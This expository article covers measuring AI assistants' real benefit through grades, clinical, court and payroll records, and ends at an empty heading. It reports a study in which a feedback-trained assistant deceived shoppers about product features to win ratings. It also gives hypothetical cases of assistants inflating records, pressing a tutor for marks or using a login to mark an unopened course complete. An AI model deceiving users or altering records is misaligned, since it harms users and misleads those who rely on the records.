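# Administrative and third-party records as measures of whether AI assistants help people

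## Why look for evidence outside the conversation

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People use them to study, understand a diagnosis, prepare for a court hearing or do office work. The easiest way to find out whether the help was good is to ask the user, through a star rating, a thumbs-up button or a survey. Schools, hospitals, insurers, courts, banks and employers also keep records on many of the same people for their own purposes, and those records sometimes show what happened after the conversation ended. Researchers have begun to use these records to measure whether assistants help people.

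### Approval and realized benefit

Suppose a student practises algebra with an assistant for a month. The assistant explains each step, her homework comes back correct, and she sincerely gives the assistant five stars. Then she fails a supervised exam taken without the assistant. Her rating records approval, meaning the user's own favourable judgement of the help. The exam result is evidence about realized benefit, meaning the improvement in a person's situation that the assistant's help caused, whether or not the person noticed it.

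The student is invented, but her case resembles a trial in Turkish high schools. Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School and her colleagues gave some classes a chatbot during mathematics practice and gave others none. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. Yet they did not think they had learned less. Students given a version that offered hints and withheld the answers solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but did no better on the test.

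Other studies find higher ratings without a detectable gain or loss in performance. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests* (2026) compared general-purpose AI with TestCompass, a tutoring tool for people learning to test software. Participants rated the general-purpose AI as more helpful, but it gave them no statistically significant advantage in how many of the program's requirements their tests covered. *Does AI Change How Students Learn*, by the economist Christian Rojas, describes two back-to-back sections of a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, only one of which was encouraged to use AI. That section rated the course and the instructor more highly on the official university evaluations but did not earn better grades. With 57 students in all, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on grades.

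Approval and benefit can also go together. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Of those who used AI, 88% called it helpful. On a test that everyone took unaided immediately afterwards, students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points above the control average of 56.3%, and a week later they still led by 3.9 points. High approval is therefore not a sign of harm, but people think well of the help whether it has taught them something, made no measurable difference or set them back, so the rating alone does not show which of these happened.

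### Ratings before and after the outcome

User ratings are a weak measure partly because of their timing. A user who rates advice at the end of a conversation has not yet bought the product, sat the exam or filed the claim, so her rating reflects how well she expects the advice to work, and the assistant helped to form that expectation.

Training makes this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training assistants, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more of the kind people favoured. The assistant therefore learns to give answers that get high ratings, even when a different answer would be better for the user.

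Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put the problem formally. Let *U* be the user's utility, the sum of what her later actions bring her, with distant results counting for less. At the end of the conversation she can only judge her expectation of *U*, and she takes that expectation over her own beliefs about the world:

*V* = E[*U*(*s*)], with the state of the world *s* drawn from her belief *b*(*s* | *z*)

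Here *z* is her state of mind after the conversation. An assistant can raise *V* by giving advice that raises *U*, or by changing *z* so that she expects things to go better than they will. Immediate ratings reward both equally. As a remedy, the paper proposes hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. That outcome comes from a model of the world that does not depend on what the assistant told her.

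The paper tests this on shopping advice. The assistant can see each product's features but the shopper cannot, and she has one firm requirement. True utility is 0 if she buys nothing, −1 if she buys something that fails the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price she paid. In one example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and two sets have it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores about 0.77. In simulations with another language model as the shopper, training on immediate feedback taught the assistant to claim features that the products lacked, and satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero.

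Liang and colleagues then ran the experiment with 200 people, recruited online and divided among 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, they randomly assigned 10 participants to an assistant trained on immediate feedback and 10 to one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

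| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before buyers knew what they had bought, they rated the two assistants about the same, with the worse one slightly ahead. Once they knew, its rating dropped by more than a full point. Collecting many more ratings would not necessarily fix this. Immediate ratings rose and fell with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but the experiment found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate feedback. How well ratings measure utility therefore depends on how the developer trained the assistant, which users cannot see.

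The experiment is small and artificial. Participants spent about five minutes on a purchase that cost them nothing, the assistants used a small 2024 model with replies written in advance, and the training feedback came from a language model rather than people. The drop would probably be a different size with a commercial assistant today. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that users judge the assistant before they see the outcome and that developers train on those judgements. The experimenters could reveal the outcome because they had a table of every product's true features. Nobody has such a table outside the laboratory, and the nearest substitute is often an institution's records.

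### A precedent among professors

Research on human teachers found the same gap long before chatbots were widely used. Universities commonly judge teaching by student evaluations, which measure approval in the sense used above. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter*, compared those evaluations with later achievement at the United States Air Force Academy, which suits this comparison unusually well. The registrar randomly assigns students to sections of the compulsory courses, so strong students cannot choose popular professors. Everyone in a course follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam, and in mathematics each professor marks one question for all students. Students must also take later courses that build on the first, whether or not they enjoyed it.

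The data covered 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007. Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse each introductory calculus professor's students did than their backgrounds would predict, a measure called value added. They estimated it separately for the calculus course and for follow-on courses in mathematics and engineering. In their March 2010 draft, student evaluations had a rank correlation of 0.36 with value added in the calculus course and −0.31 with value added in the follow-on courses. The professor who ranked last by students' achievement in follow-on courses ranked sixth best in student evaluations.

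These correlations are moderate, and a professor one standard deviation better raised scores by only about 5% of a standard deviation. The negative sign also calls for some caution, because in an earlier version of their paper, which covered all subjects, Carrell and West found only that evaluations predicted follow-on achievement poorly. Still, a university that promoted its calculus teachers based on evaluations would have learned little about who prepared students for later courses, and might have promoted the wrong people.

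The study also gives reason for caution about records. The calculus grade was an official record that individual professors had almost no room to inflate, and the popular professors did well by it. But professors' value added in calculus was negatively correlated with their value added in later courses (−0.68), although the underlying covariance was not statistically significant. Carrell and West can only speculate about why. One possibility is that some professors, who saw the exam in advance, taught closely to it. Using official records instead of opinions did not settle which professors had helped, because the answer depended on which record was used.

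### Five kinds of record

An administrative record is data that an institution collects to run its own business, such as a transcript, an insurance claim, a court docket or a payroll file. A third-party record is any record made by someone other than the user, the assistant or its developer. Many records, such as bank statements, are both. But if a shopkeeper uses the assistant, the shopkeeper's own accounts are administrative and not third-party. A test that researchers write for an experiment is third-party but not administrative.

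| Record | Who makes it | What the institution uses it for | Benefit it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades and examination results | Teachers, schools, examination boards | Certifying achievement, deciding who moves on | Learning that remains when the assistant is gone |
| Clinical records and insurance claims | Clinicians, hospitals, insurers | Treating patients, billing and paying for care | An illness caught earlier or kept under better control |
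| Court outcomes | Judges and court clerks | Managing and deciding cases | An eviction avoided, a valid claim won |
| Financial statements and account data | Businesses, accountants, banks, lenders | Tracking what people and firms own and owe | Fewer missed payments, lower debt, higher profit |
| Employer and payroll data | Employers, payroll firms | Paying and managing staff | Higher pay, a job found or kept |

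Institutions keep administrative and third-party records on everyone they deal with, including people who have never used an AI assistant, whether or not anyone is studying AI. A user who stops answering a survey still gets a grade or a payslip. However, the assistant may have helped produce the record. A clinician, for example, may let an AI draft a note that a researcher later uses as evidence. Official records can also contain opinions rather than outcomes. The course evaluations at Amherst were in the university's files, but they measured approval.

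### From a record to a cause

A record shows what happened, but not whether the assistant caused it. The student at the start failed her exam, but perhaps she would have scored even lower without the assistant, in which case it helped her. To measure the assistant's effect, a study must compare people who have it with similar people who don't. It also needs an outcome measure, which is the quantity compared between the two groups.

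In a randomized trial, chance alone decides who has the assistant, so the groups differ in talent, money and motivation only by luck. Researchers can then use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck might produce. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned students to one of two parallel computer labs, then randomly chose which lab could use AI.

Randomizing people individually sometimes fails because they share the assistant's help. A pupil with a chatbot may show the answers to a friend without one, and a doctor who has learned something from an assistant may use it with every patient. A cluster-randomized trial therefore assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician. The Turkish study did this with classrooms. Assigning groups makes the results less precise, because people in the same group resemble each other and each adds less new information. The usual correction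 divides the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the group size and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With 50 patients per clinician and *ρ* at 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so 3,450 patients provide about as much information as 1,000 randomized individually.

Some people also don't use the assistant a study offers them. About 70% of the Middlebury students who could use AI did so. Comparing only those users with the control group could mix the assistant's effect with existing differences between students, because those who chose to use AI may have been keener or more worried than those who did not. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the assistant. The 7.2 points above are an intention-to-treat estimate of the effect of having access, which is often what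 a school or hospital deciding whether to buy an assistant needs to know. If access had no effect on the students who didn't use AI, the estimated average effect on those who did is about 10 points (7.2 divided by 0.7).

People often start using assistants at different times, without random assignment. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. In an invented example, the average exam score of students who take up AI falls from 100 to 85, while that of students who never do rises from 100 to 105. The estimate is (85 − 100) − (105 − 100), or −20. Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as an easier exam, and comparing each group with its own past removes lasting differences between the groups.

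Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, applied this design to school records of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose use of AI rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. They estimate that taking up AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered monthly closed-book exam scores by 20%. The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the scores of students who adopted it and students who never did would have changed by the same amount. If some students turned to AI because they had begun to fall behind, this assumption would fail, and the estimate would treat their decline as an effect of AI even if AI had slowed it. The exam results came from the schools' grading system, but students reported the month they started using AI in a survey.

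## What makes a record independent of the assistant

In the Chinese schools that Strömberg, Lei and Wu studied, homework scores rose after students started using AI, while exam scores fell. The schools kept both records, and neither depended on what students thought of the assistant. A plausible reason is that an assistant can do a student's homework but can't take a closed-book exam for her. Even records kept by an institution can therefore depend on the assistant, so researchers need a way to tell which ones do.

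A record is independent of the assistant if the assistant can affect it only by changing the user's real result. The real result is what the record is used to measure, such as how well a student can solve equations or how badly a patient's liver is damaged.

### The definition as a formula

Suppose a trial randomly gives some people access to an assistant. Let *R* be the record, *Y* the real result and *T* access, which is 1 for people who have the assistant and 0 for people who don't. Then

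*R* = *a* + *bY* + *dT* + *e*

The constant *a* is the record's starting level, and *b* is the number of points the record rises when the real result improves by one. The term *d* is what access adds to a person's record when their real result has not changed. Everything else, such as a lucky guess or a clerk's typing error, goes into *e*, which averages zero in both groups.

Let *Y* be the user's real result, with higher values being better, and let *Y*₀ be its average without the assistant. If access raises *Y* by *t* on average, then *t* is the realized benefit. The average record is *a* + *b*(*Y*₀ + *t*) + *d* for people with access and *a* + *bY*₀ for people without it, so the groups differ by *bt* + *d*. Only *bt* comes from the benefit, and independence means that *d* = 0.

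In an invented case, *b* is 1 and a month with the assistant raises students' real skill by 2 points. The school holds a supervised exam and also marks homework, which students may do with the assistant's help.

| Record | Part from real skill (*bt*) | Part added directly (*d*) | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised exam | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Homework mark | 2 | 8 | 10 |

A researcher who has only the homework marks sees a difference of 10 and cannot tell whether students gained 10 points of skill, 2 points or none. A larger trial would estimate the 10 more precisely, but it would not show how much comes from skill and how much from *d*. Randomization doesn't help either, because it makes the groups alike at the start and *d* arises afterwards. If the researcher knew *b* and *d*, she could subtract *d* from the observed difference and divide by *b*, which gives a benefit of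 (10 − 8)/1 = 2. VanderWeele and Li (2018) derive this correction in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* and note that the data needed to estimate such errors are often missing.

The direct effect can also be negative. If a tutor suspects that a class has used AI and takes 3 points off every essay, a real gain of 2 points will look like a loss of 1.

The formula treats *d* as one number for everybody, but in real records it can vary from person to person. An assistant that turns every student's homework into the same near-perfect page adds more marks for weak students than for strong ones, so the homework no longer distinguishes between them. A more general definition covers this case. A record is independent of the assistant if, with a person's real result held fixed, giving her the assistant would not change the chance of any possible record. VanderWeele and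 Li use a statistical version of this condition, P(*R* | *Y*, *T*) = P(*R* | *Y*), with background characteristics also held fixed. Epidemiologists call measurement errors nondifferential if they meet this condition, and differential if they differ between people who had the assistant and people who did not.

### Drawing the arrows

Epidemiologists often work out where such errors come from by drawing causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The diagram for an independent record is *T* → *Y* → *R*. Any route from *T* to *R* that avoids *Y* breaks independence.

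*Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* (Hernán and Cole, 2009) adds a variable to its diagrams for everything besides the true outcome that determines what gets measured. One example is a study of whether statins, which are cholesterol drugs, damage the liver. Doctors who suspect that they do may monitor patients on statins more closely and so find more of the damage that is there. Statins would then increase recorded liver damage even if they had no effect on the liver and every record was accurate.

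The outcome can also affect the record of who was exposed. Hernán and Cole give the example of a study that asks people with dementia which drugs they used to take. The survey of Chinese students could have the same problem. If students whose marks had dropped were more likely to recall or admit using AI, their marks affected the record of *T*, and even perfectly independent exam marks would not remove that error.

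Hernán and Cole also call some errors "independent", but they mean something different. *Results on Differential and Dependent Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2012) formally defines errors as independent when the measured exposure and the measured outcome are statistically independent of each other once the true exposure and true outcome are known. Haphazard typing errors in two fields of a medical file would qualify. A record that is independent of the assistant is closer to what these epidemiologists call nondifferential.

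### Properties that resemble independence

A useful record *R* must change when the assistant helps people, provided that it changes through the outcome *Y*. Independence from the assistant is therefore almost the opposite of statistical independence. If *R* were statistically independent of *T*, it would look the same whether or not people had the assistant. An adult's height is probably independent of a tutoring program in this statistical sense, which makes it useless for judging the program.

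Objectivity is also separate from independence. Anyone who counts the pages of a report will get the same number, but an assistant can double that number without the user learning anything. An examiner who listens to a candidate explain a proof at a blackboard makes a subjective judgement, but the assistant can influence it only through what the candidate has learned.

A record does not have to be accurate, either. If an exam marks everyone 5 points too low, the error goes into *a* and cancels when a researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. Random errors make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. A record that is nearly always right can still mislead badly if its errors favor one group. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group and the pass list is wrong for only 10 of the 200. If all 10 are assistant users who failed but are listed as passing, the list inflates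 their group's pass rate by 10 percentage points.

Blinding means that the people who judge the results don't know who had the assistant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments that give people AI, recommends removing identifying data from the work, shuffling the work and using graders who have no other role in the study. This keeps a grader's opinion of AI from affecting the marks. But if an assistant wrote the essay, a blinded grader will still give it the mark it deserves, and blinding will not change *d*. A machine-scored exam taken under supervision needs no blinding.

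Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to stand for, which psychologists call the construct. A grade, for example, is meant to stand for learning. Hernán and Cole discuss body mass index, which researchers compute from height and weight and use to stand for body fat. Even if the scales are perfect, the index doesn't measure where on the body the fat is.

The 2026 guidelines describe two ways AI studies can go wrong, following an idea the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl set out in 1955. One is construct underrepresentation, where the outcome measures only the part of performance that the model makes easier. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where AI raises scores through superficial fluency or length, so *d* is above zero. Construct underrepresentation can occur even when *d* is zero. For example, a supervised vocabulary test may be entirely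 independent of a language-learning assistant and still be a poor measure of whether the student can hold a conversation.

Both ideas depend on the choice of *Y*. Some Air Force Academy professors, for example, may have taught closely to the calculus exam. Their teaching raised *Y* if *Y* is skill at that exam's questions, but if *Y* is mathematics that an engineer can still use two years later, some of the same marks belong to *d*. A researcher can't judge whether a record is independent without first saying what it is supposed to measure.

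### The argument for trusting outside records

The case for preferring a court's or an examiner's record to a user's rating has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The record-keeper took no part in the conversation with the assistant.
2. The record-keeper applies a standard of its own.
3. The record-keeper sees evidence that the assistant did not make.
4. Therefore, a difference in the record between people with and without the assistant reflects benefit.

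Premise 1 addresses the weakness of ratings. An examiner who has never spoken to the assistant has no false impression to correct, unlike the shoppers Liang and colleagues studied. But the examiner may also use an assistant. A teacher can paste an essay into the same program that wrote it and ask for a mark, and *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes health records that AI increasingly both reads and writes. A researcher can at least find out which software a school or clinic uses and for what. Software that files finished marks threatens a record's independence much less than software that proposes them. Premise 1 still needs the other two premises, because even a record-keeper who uses no AI may receive the assistant's words through the user.

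An institution's standard is valuable because nobody designed it to make the assistant look good, but it may still reward things that assistants produce easily. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on protocols for working with AI, used a language model to grade documents and found that the model's scores on one task rose with word count (correlation 0.65). If an assistant makes documents longer, a grader like this adds marks for length alone. A check against human graders suggested that the model's bias was similar across the groups in the experiment. If so, much of the bias would cancel out when the groups are compared.

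The choice of judge can also change the measured size of an effect. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed the visits found 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, whereas the language model GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer. GPT-4.1 may have caught errors that the physicians missed, or it may have preferred care that another language model had shaped. Both found an improvement, and using two kinds of judge revealed the uncertainty about its size.

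Education researchers have measured how much the standard matters. In *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, Slavin and Madden (2009) looked at studies accepted by the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government-supported review of education research. They separated "treatment-inherent" tests, which cover content only the treated children had learned, from tests of content both groups had learned. Effects are in standard deviations.

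| Subject | Content taught only to the treated group | Content taught to both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.45 | −0.03 |
| Beginning reading | +0.51 | +0.06 |

One of the reading studies tested Daisy Quest, a program that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. On the same test, children who used it scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than children who had no such lessons, but 0.46 lower than children whose teachers had taught them the skill. Whether a measure is fair therefore depends on the comparison as well as on the measure. The children who used the program did learn from it, but their scores would be misleading if taken as evidence of better reading in general or of a better way to teach the skill.

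Clearinghouse officials defended counting such tests, arguing that alignment between a test and a program is a matter of degree, with no clear cutoff. Slavin and Madden reply that a few rules settle most cases. One rule excludes any test in an unusual format that only the treated group has practised, which could easily apply when a chatbot drills students in the style of the final test. The formula is compatible with both positions because *d* is a quantity, so a record can depend on the assistant slightly or heavily, but a reviewer must still decide how much dependence to allow.

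The third premise is the most open to doubt, because institutions judge people largely through text and assistants produce text. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* examines one example, "diagnostic overcall", in which an AI-written note lists a possible diagnosis that the evidence does not support and a clinician would have left out. A later reader may take it for a real suspicion. Other evidence, such as a blood sample, an answer under questioning or a wage paid into a bank account, is much harder for an assistant to produce. Most record-keepers see both kinds. A judge may read a claim that an assistant drafted and then hear the claimant speak without one. The more the decision depends on the hearing, the smaller *d* is likely to be.

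Even if all three premises hold, they support a narrower conclusion: in a fair comparison, a difference in the record reflects a change in the real result. The comparison may be unfair because the groups differed from the start or because one group has more entries in the record than the other. Even when the comparison is fair, showing that the change was good for the user takes a separate argument. An assistant might help a man qualify for a large loan that later ruins him, and the bank's approval would be an accurate record of a harmful event.

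The results that matter most to people are often the hardest to trace to an assistant. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes how hard it is to balance outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to a language model against more meaningful ones, such as mortality. An assistant can hardly change a death record except by helping to keep the patient alive, so *d* is close to zero. But many other things also affect who dies, so in most studies *e* would be too large for researchers to detect *bt*.

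### Four ways around the real result

An assistant can make *d* non-zero by producing the work that someone judges. Suppose an apprentice electrician must find a fault in a circuit and write a report on it. Alone, he finds the fault and writes a clumsy report that earns 6 out of 10. With an assistant, he finds the same fault in the same time but hands in a polished report that earns 9. If the college wants to know whether he can find faults, *d* is 3. The same applies to AI-written homework. But if the user needs the document itself, such as a clear letter to her landlord, a better letter is part of the real result, whoever drafted it.

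Assistants also write records directly. A city housing office might let an assistant handle repair requests and mark each file "resolved" or "unresolved". If staff used to mark 45% of files as resolved and the assistant marks 60%, but just as many families still have a broken boiler, the increase comes only from changing who fills in the form. AI-written medical notes raise the same concern.

A third way an assistant can affect a record is by changing which events enter it. For example, a health assistant might urge its users to have their moles checked. More of them see a skin doctor, the doctors find more early cancers, and the clinic's files show a higher cancer rate among users than among other patients. The assistant then looks dangerous, even though it caused no cancers and may have saved lives. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) includes rules for judging bias in clinical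 trials, one of which warns that doctors are more likely to notice the events a trial is counting if the treated group makes more clinic visits.

More frequent measurement can also make a treatment look effective when it isn't. *Statistical Design of Pragmatic Trials Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Bobb, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes the planned analysis of a trial in which coordinated care for depression and opioid addiction would lead clinicians to record depression scores more often. Among earlier patients with any follow-up score, 36.9% had just one and 24.5% had five or more. In one scenario from simulated trials of 800 patients, patients had an average of 3.2 follow-up scores under usual care and 10 under treatment. Using each patient's best score made the treatment appear to work even when it had no effect on depression.

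Someone who takes a questionnaire more often has more chances to get a good score by chance. Suppose each person's scores vary randomly around the same average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of 3 scores will be about 4 points below that average, and the lowest of 10 will be nearly 8 points below it. If low scores are good and each person's lowest score is used, the group tested 10 times appears about 3.5 points healthier than the group tested 3 times. Bobb and colleagues avoided this bias with models that flexibly accounted for when each score was taken. For their trial, they chose a model that used all of a patient's scores and let the treatment's effect change over time.

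Sometimes the record is missing. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, pairs of participants in the treatment group were much less likely to produce a document, so the quality scores covered only the pairs that did. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* classes a problem like this as selection bias, which arises when the people analysed do not represent the people a study is about. If the weakest pairs gave up, the average quality of the remaining documents would rise even though nobody wrote a better one, and more careful grading would not fix this.

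Lastly, the assistant can change a record by persuading the record-keeper or acting on the record system. Suppose a student's assistant emails her tutor three times to ask for a higher mark, and the busy tutor changes 58 to 62. Or suppose a student gives an assistant her login to the college's training portal, and it marks a safety course she never opened as complete. In both cases the record improves but the student knows no more than before. Persuasion can also make a record more accurate, for example if the tutor had added up the marks wrongly and the first email led him to notice.

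### How much error it takes

Researchers seldom know *d*, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the observed difference. VanderWeele and Li show how to do this for outcomes that either happen or don't. If the housing office has marked "resolved" on the files of 30% of tenants with the assistant and 20% of tenants without it, the observed ratio is 1.5. The assistant could distort this ratio by making a correct "resolved" more likely when the problem is solved, or a false one more likely when it isn't. If access does not lower the true rate of solved problems, the true ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by the larger of these two increases, each expressed as a ratio. For example, if the assistant makes neither kind of entry more than 1.2 times as likely, the true ratio is at least 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. For the assistant to have had no real effect, at least one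 of the two increases would have to reach 1.5.

Randomized trials remove confounding on average, but they leave measurement error in place, and it can take less measurement error than confounding to produce a false result. Confounding occurs when an unmeasured factor, such as motivation, affects both who uses the assistant and how well they do. VanderWeele and Li show that to explain away an observed ratio of 1.1, such a factor would need a ratio of at least 1.43 with both use and outcome, while differential measurement error would need a ratio of only 1.1.

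The bound can be useless even when the assistant has mislabelled very few files. If false "resolved" entries rise from 1% to 3% of unsolved cases, the ratio is 3, and dividing 1.5 by 3 gives a minimum too low to be useful. In such cases, visiting a random sample of homes in each group would be more informative than further calculation.

### Questions to ask of any record

Someone who wants to use a record as evidence of benefit can look for these problems before seeing any results.

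1. Who writes it? The entry may come from a person, a measuring device or a program, and a person may have help from an assistant. If the same program drafts the records of both groups in the same way, its constant errors cancel. The danger is greater when it drafts them for one group only, or reacts differently to work that AI has produced.

2. From what evidence? It helps to trace the entry back to the last thing that the assistant could not have made, such as an exam paper written under supervision. If there is no such thing, the record may measure the assistant's own output. The answer should also cover when and how often someone collects the evidence, because closer monitoring of one group can change the record by itself.

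3. Who gains from its content? A clinic that earns more for sicker patients, or a teacher whose school is promoting the assistant, has a reason to lean one way. Evidence for ESSA (2026), which reviews research on school programs, rejects tests made by a program's developers or by the researchers themselves. It also rejects tests that children's own teachers, or others with a possible stake in the result, give individually and only for the study. A motive doesn't prove that *d* is above zero, and a record-keeper with no stake can still be fooled by a polished essay.

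4. Can the assistant see or edit it? An assistant that can read the marking scheme can fit its help to the scheme, and one with a login can change the entry. A log of who altered each entry, and when, lets a researcher compare the original records with the edited ones.

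## Grades and examination results

A transcript lists essay marks and exam marks in the same units, although students produce the work under very different conditions. The more a school controls how students work, the less an assistant can raise their marks without teaching them anything, and the closer *d* is to zero.

| Record | Who controls how the work is produced | What a higher mark shows about learning |
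|---|---|---|
| Homework mark | The student | Little by itself, because an assistant may have done the work |
| Course grade | The student for take-home work, the teacher for the rest | Depends on the mix, which transcripts rarely give |
| Supervised exam | The teacher or school | What she can do alone, usually with recent material |
| External standardized exam | An outside examining body | What she can do alone on questions her teacher did not write |
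| Later-course result | Whoever assesses the later course | Whether the learning lasted, if she can't use AI there either |

In an economics course at Brown University, the marks from two exams differed widely. According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, Roberto Serrano's students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm, in a course where the usual average was between 65% and 80%. The midterm marks alone would have suggested an exceptionally good year. Serrano suspected that most of the students had used AI and made the final a supervised exam. The average on the final was 48.6%, the lowest in the course's history. The two exams had different questions, and of the 86 students, 18 dropped the course and nine missed the final, so the 47-point gap does not measure how much AI raised the midterm marks.

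School records from China allow a closer comparison, because Strömberg and colleagues had data on homework, monthly exams and entrance exams from the same schools. The homework platform also logged when students opened and submitted each assignment. After students took up AI, the time between opening and submitting fell from 64 minutes to about 45, while their marks rose.

The students' own teachers write and mark the monthly exams, and a teacher whose class is falling behind might set easier questions, which would hide part of the loss. Strömberg and colleagues therefore checked county-wide exams, where every school uses the same questions, and found a fall of about 23%, close to the 20% on the monthly exams. Outside experts write and mark the high-school and college entrance exams, which cover several years of material. Students who had taken up AI scored about 7% lower on these, but the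 estimated losses were 24% on the high-school exam and 18% on the college exam for those who had started at least two years earlier. A slow decline makes sense, since a student who took up AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material for that June's exam without it. The entrance-exam evidence is weaker because each student had only one or two scores, so the researchers could not check for parallel trends as they did with the monthly exams.

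These effects are very large: in mathematics alone, the loss on monthly exams was 0.84 standard deviations. By contrast, *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (Huntington-Klein, 2026) found no meaningful effect on average scores in either direction. Huntington-Klein identified areas where students relied heavily on ChatGPT by how much its use dropped during the summer holidays of 2023 and 2024. The results may differ partly because his averages include students who did not use ChatGPT. The Chinese estimates imply that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% in the two school years to June 2024, before most students had started using it. Still, his result is a reason not to assume that losses as large as those in one Chinese county occur everywhere.

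### More A grades at a Texas university

Course grades are harder to interpret than homework or exam scores because they usually combine the two. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied course grades at a large, selective public university in Texas. Texas law requires public universities to post undergraduate syllabi online, and this university also publishes the number of students who received each letter grade in each course section. Chirikov followed 319 courses that ran every fall from 2018 to 2025 with more than 20 students, a total of 507,076 enrollments.

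He needed to know how much AI could help with each course's work, using a measure that AI had not already affected. He therefore used syllabi published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. A language model listed the tasks in each syllabus, such as "write essay" or "present findings", and counted repeated tasks once. A course's exposure is the share of its tasks that involve writing or coding, so it runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.24. Chirikov then estimated

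grade outcome = course effect + year effect + *β* × (after 2022) × (exposure) + error

This is another difference-in-differences design. Here *β* is the extra change after 2022 in a course made up entirely of writing and coding, compared with a course that had neither. For the share of A grades, which averaged 44% in 2022, *β* was 13 percentage points (standard error 3). For the average grade, it was 0.12 points on a four-point scale. Before ChatGPT's release, grades in more and less exposed courses had followed similar trends.

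Few courses consist entirely of writing and coding. At the average exposure (0.24), the 13-point estimate implies a rise of about 3 percentage points in A grades. When Chirikov compared courses that had any writing or coding with those that had none, the difference was 4 points.

Grades changed mostly near the top of the scale. The share of A-minus grades fell by 4 points and the share of B-plus grades by 3, while C grades and below barely changed. The typical change looks more like an A-minus becoming an A than the one Chirikov describes in Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026): "We have a C student who is now an A student." There may be such students, but his data contain only course totals, so they can't identify them.

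### Substitution or learning

Grades could have risen because students learned more with AI, or because stronger students moved into writing courses. Chirikov tested these explanations by splitting courses at the median share of the grade that came from take-home work, which was 30%. Under either explanation, grades should also have risen in courses that relied on exams, because the students would do better on exams too. If AI was doing the work, grades should have risen mainly where students worked unsupervised.

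In courses with little homework, greater exposure to AI raised the share of A grades by 1.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was 16 percentage points larger in courses with more homework. This suggests substitution, where AI does work the student would otherwise have done. Average grades followed the same pattern, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

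This test does not rule out learning as the explanation, because AI might teach students most when they have plenty of homework to practise on. Chirikov could not check this because he had only final grades, not separate marks for homework and exams. The Chinese schools recorded both, and the marks moved in opposite directions. The Chinese students were in secondary school and the Texas students were undergraduates, but the Chinese result makes substitution the more likely explanation in Texas too.

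Chirikov also repeated the analysis with oral presentations, which AI can help prepare but can't deliver, in place of writing and coding. If grading had simply become more generous after the pandemic in courses with a lot of coursework, courses with many presentations might also have given more A grades. He found no significant effect, with an estimated rise of 6 points and a standard error of 9. This result adds little because the 95% confidence interval, about −12 to 24, includes both zero and the 13 points he found for writing and coding.

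The study covers one university and leaves out small seminars. It measures each course's exposure to AI from the syllabus and has no data on which students used AI or how, so it cannot separate students who had AI write their essays from those who learned from its feedback. In earlier work, Chirikov found that instructors in more exposed courses were more likely to adopt AI policies, which suggests that the exposure measure identifies courses where AI mattered.

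### Two other universities

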